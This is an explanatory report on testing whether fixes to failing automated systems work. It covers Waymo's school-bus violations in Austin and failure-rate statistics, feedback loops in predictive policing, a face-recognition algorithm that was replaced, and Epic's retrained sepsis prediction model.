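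The full release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The recovery was quick by the standards of the failures described so far, and OpenAI didn't first have to work out exactly what had gone wrong. But it couldn't undo any advice that people had already acted on, and a release spread over a week or two would have exposed fewer people.

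Both safeguards are less useful when the update is a repair. Releasing it slowly keeps the faulty version in use for longer, as happened while Waymo installed its school-bus hotfix over 12 days. Rolling it back restores the old fault everywhere. The maker then needs a third option that doesn't depend on either version of the model, such as keeping its cars off the roads where the fault appears.

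## How much failure-free operation shows that a rare failure is fixed?

After an update, a rare failure would often not recur for a while even if the update had changed nothing, so the maker may wrongly conclude that the repair worked. The less often the failure happened before the update, the longer the system must run without it before its absence is good evidence of a repair.

### The rule of three

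Statisticians often describe rare events with the Poisson model. It assumes that failures happen independently of one another at a constant average rate λ, per week or per mile. The probability of exactly k failures in n weeks or miles is then

P(k) = e^(−λn) (λn)^k / k!

For no failures at all, this reduces to e^(−λn). To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set the probability of the clean run to 5%:

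e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n miles, weeks or patients without a failure. If a program reads 3,000 scans that contain a certain tumour and finds it every time, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about one in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, but no failure-free run can prove that it is zero.

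A system therefore has to run without failure for about three times the average interval between the old failures before the run is good evidence of any improvement. Cruise's fleet would have needed to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without dragging a pedestrian to show that the repair had any effect, based on the company's estimate of how rarely this would happen.

### The RAND calculation

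Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, did a similar calculation for road deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse. If R is the chance of getting through one mile without a death, the confidence C after n clean miles is 1 − Rⁿ, which gives

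n = ln(1 − C) / ln R ≈ 275 million miles

The rule of three gives the same answer. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below a limit, would require 8.8 billion miles of driving and about 96 deaths. The same fleet would need 400 years to drive that distance.

A larger fleet would finish sooner. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But the cars would still have to drive the same total distance, and if they were as dangerous as human drivers, about 96 people would die.

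The required distance also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level, about 64 million miles without a death would be enough, but cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass the test half the time. The distances are manageable for more common failures. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about four million miles without a reported injury would be enough for 95% confidence.

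These figures assume that neither the cars nor the roads change during the test, which is never true. Another engineer in the same discussion defended such calculations as a check on overconfidence. If someone lacks the evidence to support a claim even under these ideal conditions, the claim is certainly too strong.

### Clean school weeks in Austin

Waymo's cars illegally passed Austin's school buses often enough for a similar test to take weeks or months. Austin ISD's *2025–2026 Calendar* has 61 school days, or 12.2 five-day weeks, between the start of term and the lawyers' letter of 20 November. The 19 violations in that period agree with the district's figure of 1.5 a week. If that rate had not changed, the chance of two school weeks without a violation would have been e^(−3), or 5%. Showing a larger improvement takes much longer.

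| Claim | New rate must be below | Clean school weeks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Some improvement | 1.5 a week | 2 |
| Tenfold reduction | 0.15 a week | 20 |
| Hundredfold reduction | 0.015 a week | 200 |

Austin's school year has about 34 five-day weeks of classes, so a hundredfold reduction would take almost six years to demonstrate.

Between the letter and mid-January, the cars didn't have two school weeks without a violation. The district's count rose from 19 to 24. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* dates one of the five new violations to 1 December, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates the others to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. Schools were open for 23 days, or 4.6 school weeks, from 21 November to 14 January. At the old rate, one would expect 6.9 violations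 in that time, with a 31% chance of five or fewer. (Rounding up to five weeks gives 7.5 expected violations and a 24% chance.) The NTSB also lists an incident on 14 January, which the district's count may not include. If it is a sixth violation, the chance of six or fewer at the old rate is 46%.

This record can't distinguish a partial improvement from none. An update that did nothing could easily have produced it, and if the hotfix had halved the rate, there would still have been a 27% chance of five or more violations. The record is strong evidence against a large improvement, because after a tenfold reduction that chance would have been less than one in 1,000. A few incidents after a fix can refute a strong claim after much less operation than a clean record would need to prove it.

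The record improved later in the winter. The Texas Tribune reported 25 tickets by early March, which means the district had added only one in about seven school weeks. The old rate would predict 10 or 11, and the chance of one or none at that rate is about one in 3,000. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the drop, but the drop came about two months after Waymo finished installing the hotfix.

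Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports one more violation, on 25 March. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. If that holds for Austin from 25 March, its cars had about 19 clean school weeks by 6 November, when NHTSA opened its recall query. This count accounts for the autumn holidays in *Austin Independent School District Calendar 2026–2027* (2026). The rule of three puts the rate below about 0.16 violations a week, roughly a tenth of the earlier rate. This is the best statistical evidence in Waymo's favour, though it relies on the company's own statement and starts counting just after a failure. Supporting a hundredfold reduction would take about ten times as many clean weeks.

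### What spoils a before-and-after comparison

All these calculations use school weeks. Calendar weeks would have made the hotfix look like a clear success, mostly because they include Thanksgiving and Christmas, when there were few school buses to pass. There were nearly eight calendar weeks between the lawyers' letter and mid-January. At the old rate, about 12 violations would be expected in that time, and the chance of five or fewer would be only 2%.

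A growing fleet biases the comparison the other way. Waymo's June 2026 recall covered 26% more cars than the one in December, so we would expect about 26% more violations even if each car drove as before. Routes also change. Waymo had expanded its Austin service area to 140 square miles by January, and the new neighbourhoods may have more or fewer bus stops.

The number of recorded violations also depends on how they are found and confirmed. According to FOX 7 Austin, the district's police learned nothing about Waymo's cars from bus drivers, and the Atlanta incident prompted them to search their footage. A violation enters the count only after the camera software flags it, a contractor's staff agree and the police confirm it. If any of these checks becomes stricter or more lenient, the count changes even if the driving doesn't. There may also be simple mistakes, since one of the dates given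 for the December violations, the 13th, was a Saturday.

Recent weeks also tend to look better than they were, because some violations are counted late. In its letter of 20 November, Austin ISD said it had learned of three more violations in the previous two days, but the latest of the 19 had happened on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

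Makers tend to act after a bad spell, which is likely to end even if they do nothing, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. At a constant rate of 1.5 violations a week, about one week in 15 will have four or more by chance. If a company announces a repair after each such week and the repairs do nothing, the following weeks will still average 1.5 violations, which will look like an improvement of more than 60%.

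Because the Austin violations had more than one cause, a good repair could look like a failure. Suppose all 12 citations that Waymo linked to the recalled defect were among Austin's first 19 violations, and the hotfix removed that defect completely. The other seven would then have come from causes the hotfix didn't address, and at their rate one would expect 2.6 more violations by mid-January. The chance of five or more would be about 13%. The same five violations are therefore compatible with either a complete repair of the reported defect or no repair. Waymo also changed other aspects of the cars' behaviour around school buses in the same release, so even a sharp fall wouldn't have shown which change was responsible.

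Failures may also come in clusters, contrary to the Poisson model, as when seven Waymo cars entered a closed freeway lane on the same day. If school-bus violations came in groups of three, an average of 1.5 a week would mean one group every two weeks, and the chance of two weeks without a violation would be 37% instead of 5%.

Software updates make a long clean run hard to get. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a test can support a reliability claim only for the version tested. If a maker releases new software every four weeks, no version can have more than four clean weeks, which can show at best that the failure rate is below 0.75 a week, half the old Austin rate. To add up the clean weeks of several versions, the maker has to show that each version was at least as safe as the one before. For the same reason, the total miles Waymo's driverless cars have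 driven don't count as one long test of its current software.

Finally, a maker that chooses when to stop counting can wait for a lucky stretch without failures. At 1.5 violations a week, any particular two-week period has only a 5% chance of being clean, but the chance of at least one clean two-week stretch during a school year is more than 90%. A maker that declares success at the first such stretch will almost always get to do so, even if it has repaired nothing. It can avoid this by announcing in advance when the test starts and ends, and what will count as a failure.

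### Why "most incidents came after the fix" is not a rate

NHTSA's statement that most of the school-bus incidents came after the repair compares counts from periods of different lengths. According to Austin's calendars, schools were open for 58 days from the start of term until Waymo finished the repair on 17 November 2025, and for 163 days from then until NHTSA opened its query. The rate per school day would have fallen by about 64% if just over half of the incidents came after the repair, but more than tripled if nine in ten did. "Most" could describe either case, so the statement doesn't show whether the rate fell or rose. If the fleet grew, the change in the rate per car would look better in both cases.

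Austin's count doesn't follow the national pattern, because 19 of its roughly 26 violations came before Waymo finished the repair. The post-repair incidents that make up NHTSA's majority therefore probably happened largely in other cities, or were ones that Waymo found in its own records and nobody ticketed. NHTSA had asked Waymo in December for details of such incidents, and a company that searches its logs for a federal investigation will find cases it would otherwise have missed. According to Bot Mutiny, the public part of the agency's filing lists only eight Austin citations, and it isn't clear why.

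The query also leaves out part of the fleet, since it covers nearly three-quarters of the cars that Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. If the newer cars behave differently, the agency's count won't show it.

### Learning faster than one failure at a time

Counting violations per encounter with a stopped school bus would remove the effects of holidays and fleet growth, and would let Waymo combine data from different cities. If its cars met 300 stopped buses a week in Austin, the old rate would be 0.5% per encounter, and showing a tenfold reduction would take 6,000 encounters without a violation. That would take 20 weeks in Austin alone, or two weeks if nine other cities each had as many encounters. The two-week figure holds only if buses and streets elsewhere are as difficult as Austin's. Waymo evidently has some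 figures of this kind, because its recall report mentions an analysis of "increased rates of events". Publicly, it has told FOX 7 Austin only that it has seen "material improvement".

The records need enough detail to separate dangerous failures from harmless ones. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned move or intervenes. In the paper's example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, intervenes needlessly twice and misses a danger twice. If the log recorded only that there were four failures, an assessor couldn't tell how many were dangerous. Salako and Muhammad found that conclusions from such coarse records can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to be cautious. Detailed records are harder to make because someone has to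 judge each decision. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking.

Near misses are more frequent than failures, so a change in their rate can be detected sooner. If Waymo's cars stopped dangerously late for ten buses for each one they passed, there would be about 15 late stops a week, and a large improvement would be visible within days. But near misses are a reliable guide only if the repair doesn't change the ratio of near misses to failures. The November hotfix could easily have changed it, because it was meant to keep a stopped car from setting off again and might have had no effect on late stops.

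Companies have long published a similar substitute, the number of disengagements, in which a human test driver takes over from the software. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fitted trends to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. A longer study, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), argued that such trends help in planning tests but shouldn't be the basis for safety decisions. A release can be worse than the one before it even when disengagements are falling overall.

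Staged tests produce encounters on demand. If each of the two cars at Waymo's December session in Austin had driven past a bus every two minutes for four hours, they would have made 240 passes. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1.25% per pass. That would be weak evidence of a fix if the old failure rate on the road was 0.5%, since unrepaired cars would have had a 30% chance of completing the test without a failure.

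Recreating a scene in which the old software often fails is much more informative. If the old version fails to stop for the bus half the time and the new one stops correctly in ten out of ten runs, the chance of ten correct stops without any improvement is about one in 1,000. The runs have to differ in ways that matter, such as the car's speed or the angle of the sun, because ten identical runs may provide no more evidence than one. The result applies only to scenes of that kind.

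Engineers can use the same idea in simulation by making rare situations common and then correcting for it. The method is called importance sampling. They draw each scene x with a probability q(x) that favours difficult scenes, instead of its real probability p(x), and estimate the failure rate as

(1/n) Σ p(x_i)/q(x_i), adding up only the scenes in which the car failed

Suppose one stopped bus in 1,000 is half hidden behind a truck. Engineers simulate 10,000 encounters with stopped buses and hide the bus this way in half of them. The car fails 50 times, always with a hidden bus. Each failure gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 1/500, so the estimated failure rate is one in 100,000 encounters. If the engineers had hidden only one bus in 1,000, as on the road, they would probably have seen no failures in 10,000 encounters.

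The estimate is accurate only if its inputs are. If hidden buses are ten times as common as the engineers thought, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. The simulated sensors must also fail in the same way as real ones. Salako and Muhammad cite recent calls for firmer statistical grounds for deciding when to stop such testing and how far to trust the simulator.

### Using what was known before the test

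The rule of three considers only how far a car has driven without a failure. Makers usually also have evidence from design reviews, simulations and tests of backup systems. Bayesian statistics combines this evidence with the driving record by starting with a prior, which gives a probability for each possible failure rate before the test, and updating it with the results.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, researchers in software reliability, argued in the 1990s that some systems have to be so reliable that no feasible amount of testing could establish it, so other evidence has to supply part of the confidence. Zhao and colleagues, who include Strigini, worked out how much it could supply for driverless cars. A full prior requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify. They ask for less. The maker sets a goal for the failure rate, ε, and states how confident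 it is before road testing, θ, that the car meets the goal. They then work out the result for the least favourable prior that fits this statement. For a clean record, the distance needed for 95% confidence that the rate is below a limit p is approximately

n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

In their example, the goal is to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and the limit is the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used. A maker with 90% prior confidence of meeting the goal needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. With 10% confidence, it needs 476 million. But after 43 deaths, even the maker with 90% prior confidence would need 79 billion miles to show a death rate 20% below the human one, compared with five billion in the RAND calculation.

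The same formula works for Austin's school weeks. Suppose Waymo's goal was a hundredfold reduction and it wanted to show at least a tenfold one. With 90% prior confidence, it would need about 5.5 school weeks without a violation instead of 20. With 50% it would need about 22, and with 10% about 38. The time required therefore depends on how much prior confidence is justified. Good staged tests might justify 90% for a first repair. After five more violations in December and January, a regulator would have had good reason to assign much lower confidence to the next repair.

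Retraining raises the same question about the miles driven before an update. Zhao and colleagues consider an old version with 69 million clean miles and a new one that its maker believes is at least as safe. If the maker could be certain of that, it could count all the old miles and would need no new ones. With 99% certainty, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. With 80% certainty, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed. This is because the maker started with 90% confidence that the old version met the goal, but has only a weaker belief that the new one is at least as safe as the old. Given how often updates break things, a maker would need strong regression tests to justify even 99% certainty.

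Researchers have since extended these methods. Salako and Muhammad describe work that uses evidence from before a change when there is little from after it. They also describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to release cars in stages. Each stage without a failure supports a prediction for a limited period ahead, and that prediction determines how far the maker may expand in the next stage. After a school-bus repair, a maker using this approach might start with a few cars on a few bus routes, so that few children would be at risk while there was still little evidence.

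## Did new data and new models repair predictive policing?

Austin's school bus cameras recorded Waymo's cars regardless of what software the cars ran. Predictive policing, in which police use software to forecast crime, has no such independent record. The software learns from police files, and its forecasts can affect what officers later add to them. Collecting more of this data can leave an error in place or make it worse.

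Some systems forecast where crime will happen, so that police can patrol there. PredPol, a widely used American product whose maker renamed it Geolitica in 2021, listed boxes about 500 feet across for officers to visit on each shift. Its algorithm, adapted from earthquake research, starts with a background rate of crime for each area and raises the forecast there for a while after every recorded crime, much as aftershocks are more likely after an earthquake. Other systems forecast which people will commit or suffer violence, as Chicago's Strategic Subject List did.

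### What police records measure

A crime gets into police records only if somebody reports it or an officer comes across it, and the police then decide to record it. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites American survey figures from 2018 which suggest that the police learn of 63% of robberies but only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. Victims and witnesses supply about 80% of crime reports and police at the scene about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). Drug possession usually has no victim to report it, so records of it depend much more on where officers look.

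In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) used drug crime to test how far police records differ from where crime actually occurs. They combined a national health survey with a computer-generated population matching Oakland, California's, and estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. But police had made about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

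They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on police drug records for each day of 2011. It mostly picked areas that the records already over-represented. Targeted policing would have affected Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. In a second simulation, they assumed that officers sent to a location would record 20% more crime there, and added those records to the data. The algorithm became increasingly confident that most of the crime was in the places it had already picked.

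PredPol defended itself by saying that it left drug crime out of its forecasts because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that she and Isaac had chosen drugs because an independent estimate existed, and that the argument applied to any unrepresentative records. That is a fair warning about the method, but their study shows what the algorithm would have done with drug records, and no city is known to have used it that way.

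### How patrols can confirm a false forecast

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses mathematical models to show how such a feedback loop develops. The simplest model has one officer and two districts. The officer visits one district each day, chosen at random, and each district's chance of being chosen equals its share of all recorded crime. If the officer finds a crime, it is added to the records, which makes a visit to that district slightly more likely the next day.

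Suppose crime is equally common in districts A and B, but A starts with more records because police used to patrol it more. An officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on any visit to either district.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded crimes at the start | 60 | 40 |
| Expected visits in 100 days | 60 | 40 |
| Expected new crimes recorded | 6 | 4 |
| Total records afterwards | 66 | 44 |
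| Share of future patrols | 60% | 40% |

The new records match the forecast, so the forecast looks accurate. Another 100 days, or another 10,000, would on average give the same 60:40 split. Ensign and colleagues show that A's share eventually settles at a value drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. With 60 and 40 records, there is only about a 2% chance that A ends up with half the patrols or fewer. With six and four, A's share could plausibly settle anywhere from 30% to 86%. Patrols assigned by coin toss would eventually show that the districts are the same, but the system's patrols would not in either case.

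If the true crime rates differ even slightly, such as 10% and 11% in an example from Ensign and colleagues, the model eventually sends every patrol to one district. But this can take an extremely long time. At those rates, if both districts start with equal records, the higher-crime district has twice as many records as the other only after the other's records have grown about a thousandfold. A system that discards old records, as PredPol does, would shift patrols to one district faster.

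The researchers also simulated the two Oakland districts with the most recorded drug crime. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first district, but the model eventually sent all of them there. Adding residents' reports, weighted the same as crimes that officers discovered, reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

### A repair that discards data

Their correction discards some records of crimes that officers find because the forecast sent them to a district. The chance of discarding a record equals that district's share of patrols. In the example, the system would keep 40% of A's six new records and 60% of B's four, or an average of 2.4 from each. The two districts' records would then grow equally, and the patrols would gradually approach an even split. An alternative is to keep every record but give less weight to those from heavily patrolled districts.

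In 300 simulated one-year runs, Ensign and colleagues filtered the data this way before giving it to PredPol's algorithm. Its forecasts remained noisy but then fluctuated around the right ratio. The repair required knowing how the data had been produced, but no new data or model.

The correction also requires strong assumptions. Officers must find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and residents must report it at its true rate. Every district must get some patrols, and the records must distinguish crimes that officers found from those that residents reported. The crime reports that police in Plainfield, New Jersey, released to journalists didn't make this distinction. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction may fail if reporting is uneven.

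### Do victims' reports avoid the problem?

PredPol and the maker of a rival product, HunchLab, said they relied on victims' crime reports instead of arrests. This removes the most direct way patrols affect the data. Akpinar and colleagues used a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, to test whether relying on victims' reports also removes the bias. The share of victims who had told the police ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 districts.

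In Usaquén, 18% of residents had been victims of crime in the past six months and 13% of those had reported it, or about 23 reports per 1,000 residents. In Kennedy, 13% had been victims and 28% of them had reported it, or about 36 reports per 1,000. Police records would therefore make Kennedy look worse, although crime was more common in Usaquén.

The researchers simulated six years of crime with these rates and trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of it. Each day the model picked the 50 one-square-kilometre cells with the most predicted crime. When trained on every crime, it picked about the right number of cells in each district. When trained only on reported crimes, it picked 20% of the right number in Usaquén and 126% in Kennedy. A simple moving average made similar errors, so changing the model didn't help. More years of reports wouldn't have helped either, because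 victims in Usaquén would still have reported crimes less often.

Akpinar and colleagues then divided each district's forecast by its reporting rate. That brought the number of cells chosen per district closer to the truth, but the model still often chose the wrong cells within a district. Correcting this would require representative surveys in hundreds of small areas. The surveys would have to be local because poor or minority neighbourhoods may not always report less. In one American study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, victims reported 44% of assaults in which both people were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairs.

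### Field trials and Los Angeles

The best argument for predictive policing comes from trials in which police used the forecasts. In Pittsburgh, a randomised trial found that serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones. There was no sign that it had moved nearby, and officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols, according to Akpinar and colleagues. The patrols could therefore have added few arrests to the data behind the next forecast. If patrols deter crime, they may even produce the opposite feedback, because a well-patrolled area will generate fewer reports. But a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence of a reduction in crime.

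PredPol's developers ran their own trials with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. According to the summary in *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), the software identified risky places better than crime analysts did and reduced crime by comparison. The developers later reported that in Los Angeles, people of colour were arrested at about the same rate whether software or analysts had chosen the places, according to The Markup (2021), a technology news site. This is evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts, but both could still be biased, because analysts work from police records too.

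Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in April 2020, with its police chief citing the financial strain of the pandemic. A year earlier, the department's inspector general could not determine whether the software reduced crime. The programme therefore ended with the dispute about its data unresolved.

It is also unclear how far PredPol's forecasts changed policing elsewhere. In *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases*, Sankin, Mehrotra and colleagues analysed 5.9 million forecasts and found that they mostly avoided whiter neighbourhoods. But The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) found that, in 11 police departments that shared arrest data, arrests in the listed places were no more common on days with a forecast than on days without one. A feedback loop requires officers to follow the forecasts, and many may not have. The loop is well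 established mathematically, but nobody has measured its size in a working police department.

### Plainfield's unused forecasts

Plainfield bought the software but hardly used it, which made its records unusually good for testing accuracy. When officers visit a listed place and no crime happens, the forecast may have been wrong or the officers may have deterred someone. In Plainfield, officers had visited only 129 of 23,760 listed places, and police officials said even those visits were coincidences, so the records were much like those from a silent trial. The Markup removed the visited places and compared the remaining 23,631 forecasts from 2018 with crime reports.

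Fewer than 100 forecasts matched a reported crime of the right type, place and shift. The success rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries. These rates understate the software's performance, because police recorded only 336 crimes of the types it forecast. Even if each crime had matched one forecast, the success rate would have been only about 1.4%. A better measure is the share of crimes the software predicted, which was 34 of 336, or 10%. The Markup considered this slightly better than picking places at random, though an officer who knew the town might have done as well.

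The maker didn't respond with a retrained version that outsiders could test. It had already warned police in Elgin, Illinois, after they complained about the forecasts, that the software might not work well in places with little crime, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). The company could have stated this limit before selling a subscription to Plainfield, which has about half Elgin's population. By 2022 it was also offering cheaper packages without automated forecasts.

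Plainfield dropped the software, and Wired reported in 2023 that Geolitica would close at the end of that year. SoundThinking, another police technology company, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers. SoundThinking said it had not bought any of the crime-prediction code, so its product was a replacement for Geolitica's, not a repaired version.

### Chicago's six versions

Chicago's police kept revising their model. The first version of the Strategic Subject List, from 2013, scored people by how often they had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim, or with an associate of such a person. Police commanders received the names of 426 people at high risk, but little guidance on what to do with them.

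Saunders and colleagues at RAND followed what happened over the next year. Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims were on the list. People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who weren't on it, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That figure is based on only nine arrests among people on the list and five in the comparison group. Police told the researchers they had used the list to look for suspects after shootings, which could explain the difference. Homicides in the city fell after the list came out, but the decline had already begun.

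When RAND published its evaluation in August 2016, the police replied that it was out of date. Version 5 of the model was "more than 3 times as accurate", according to the Chicago Police Department's *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016), and relied on people's own recent involvement in violence instead of their associates'. A list that found three times as many future victims would have included nine of the 405. But the main problem RAND had identified was that officers didn't know how to use the forecasts to prevent violence, which a more accurate list wouldn't solve. The police did say they had extended a programme of home visits, with offers of social services, to every district.

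No independent evaluation confirmed the improvement. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that neither the police nor RAND had evaluated Versions 2 to 5, although the police had referred in 2016 to "repeated quantitative evaluations". The police revised the model faster than anyone evaluated it, so they could dismiss each criticism as applying to an old version.

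The police also didn't update anyone's score between August 2016, when they announced Version 5's accuracy, and January 2019. Someone shot in 2017 would have kept the same score, and someone first arrested that year would have had none. The data also included people who had supposedly committed crimes after they died. By July 2018, nearly 400,000 people had scores that any officer could look up.

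Version 6 replaced the list in January 2019 and no longer counted gang affiliation or drug arrests, which depend heavily on where police look. But it still counted arrests for violence and weapons offences, whether or not they led to a conviction. If being on the list made an arrest more likely, as RAND's figures suggest, the list could have raised people's later scores. Nobody has tested whether this happened. Chicago ended the programme on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal grant ran out. The police had made no plan to continue without the grant and didn't have their own copy of the model, which a local university had built.

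Better prediction was possible, however. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, trained a new model on Chicago police records covering almost 644,000 people. When tested on data it had not trained on, the model was highly accurate at predicting who would be shot in the next 18 months. Being shot is also a more reliable outcome to predict than being arrested, because it depends much less on where officers patrol. Officials could use such a model to direct people to social services, but its accuracy doesn't show that any service would keep them from being shot.

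### Later research and a replaced face-recognition system

RAND researchers said in a presentation that the operational presence of person-based prediction in the United States is now "near zero". Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol began, banned predictive policing in 2020. Kent's police stopped using PredPol in 2018, after finding it hard to show that it reduced crime.

Researchers still lack a complete record of crime to test repairs against. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulates policing in Baltimore and treats the city's recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened, though it acknowledges that this is untrue. It also assumes that residents of every neighbourhood report crime at the same rate, which did not hold in Bogotá. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026)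 compares each area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas and flags the unusual ones for an audit, but it does not try to estimate how much crime goes unreported.

British police have had a clearer test of a replacement model in facial recognition. The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm police forces used to search a national database of police photographs. At one setting, it produced false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Police chiefs raised the score required for a match, which reduced the disparity. But the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and the chiefs reversed the change after forces complained.

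In December 2025 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, said it had bought a new facial recognition algorithm. Independent tests had found that it could run without statistically significant bias at suitable settings, and the ministry planned more tests for 2026. Laboratory tests are more informative for facial recognition than for crime forecasting because the testers know whose face is in each photograph, so they can run the old and new algorithms on the same pictures and count the mistakes. But the result holds only at the settings they tested, and police had already gone back to a biased setting once because it gave them more leads.

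## Did retraining repair failing medical AI?

Researchers can test a repaired medical model more easily than a repaired crime forecast, because hospitals monitor patients and usually find out who became ill. The best-documented case is a model for predicting sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. Its maker replaced it after outside researchers found that it performed poorly.

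### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the software that many American hospitals use to keep patient records. In 2018 it released a model that repeatedly scored each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Early warning matters because each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in deaths, according to research cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026).

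In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Patients had sepsis in 7% of the stays. The researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen stay with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen stay without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

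At the alert threshold tested, the model flagged 18% of hospitalised patients but caught only 33% of sepsis cases. Out of every 1,000 stays, about 181 had an alert, and only 22 of those involved sepsis. The model missed another 44 cases.

The gap came partly from how Epic had defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by reflecting that suspicion. Dutta and colleagues report that when Kamran and colleagues (2024) counted only scores from before treatment, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Adding more records with the same billing codes and antibiotic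 orders would not have fixed either problem.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined the outside tests of Epic's sepsis model and found an AUC of 0.65, so Michigan's result was not a fluke. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to Malcom in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

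### What Epic changed, and whether it worked

Epic released a second version in 2022, trained on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition of sepsis based on organs failing around the time that doctors test for and treat an infection. Epic also replaced the original formula, a weighted sum of patient measurements, with a large set of small decision trees. It let each hospital retrain the model on its own patients, which is meant to deal with distribution shift between hospitals. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, retrained it on about 250,000 of its own patient visits.

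Three independent evaluations came out in 2026. Wong, Currey and colleagues studied four health systems, including Michigan's (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Dutta and colleagues tested the version that Mass General Brigham had retrained. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested Epic's standard version, without local retraining, at the Tufts hospitals around Boston (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). The table compares results at thresholds that caught about 60% of sepsis cases.

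| Evaluation | Hospital visits | Retrained locally? | AUC | Flagged visits that involved sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, old model | 227,091 | No | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues, new model | same visits | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, new model | 198,494 | Yes | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, new model | 31,951 | No | 0.86 | 14.5% |

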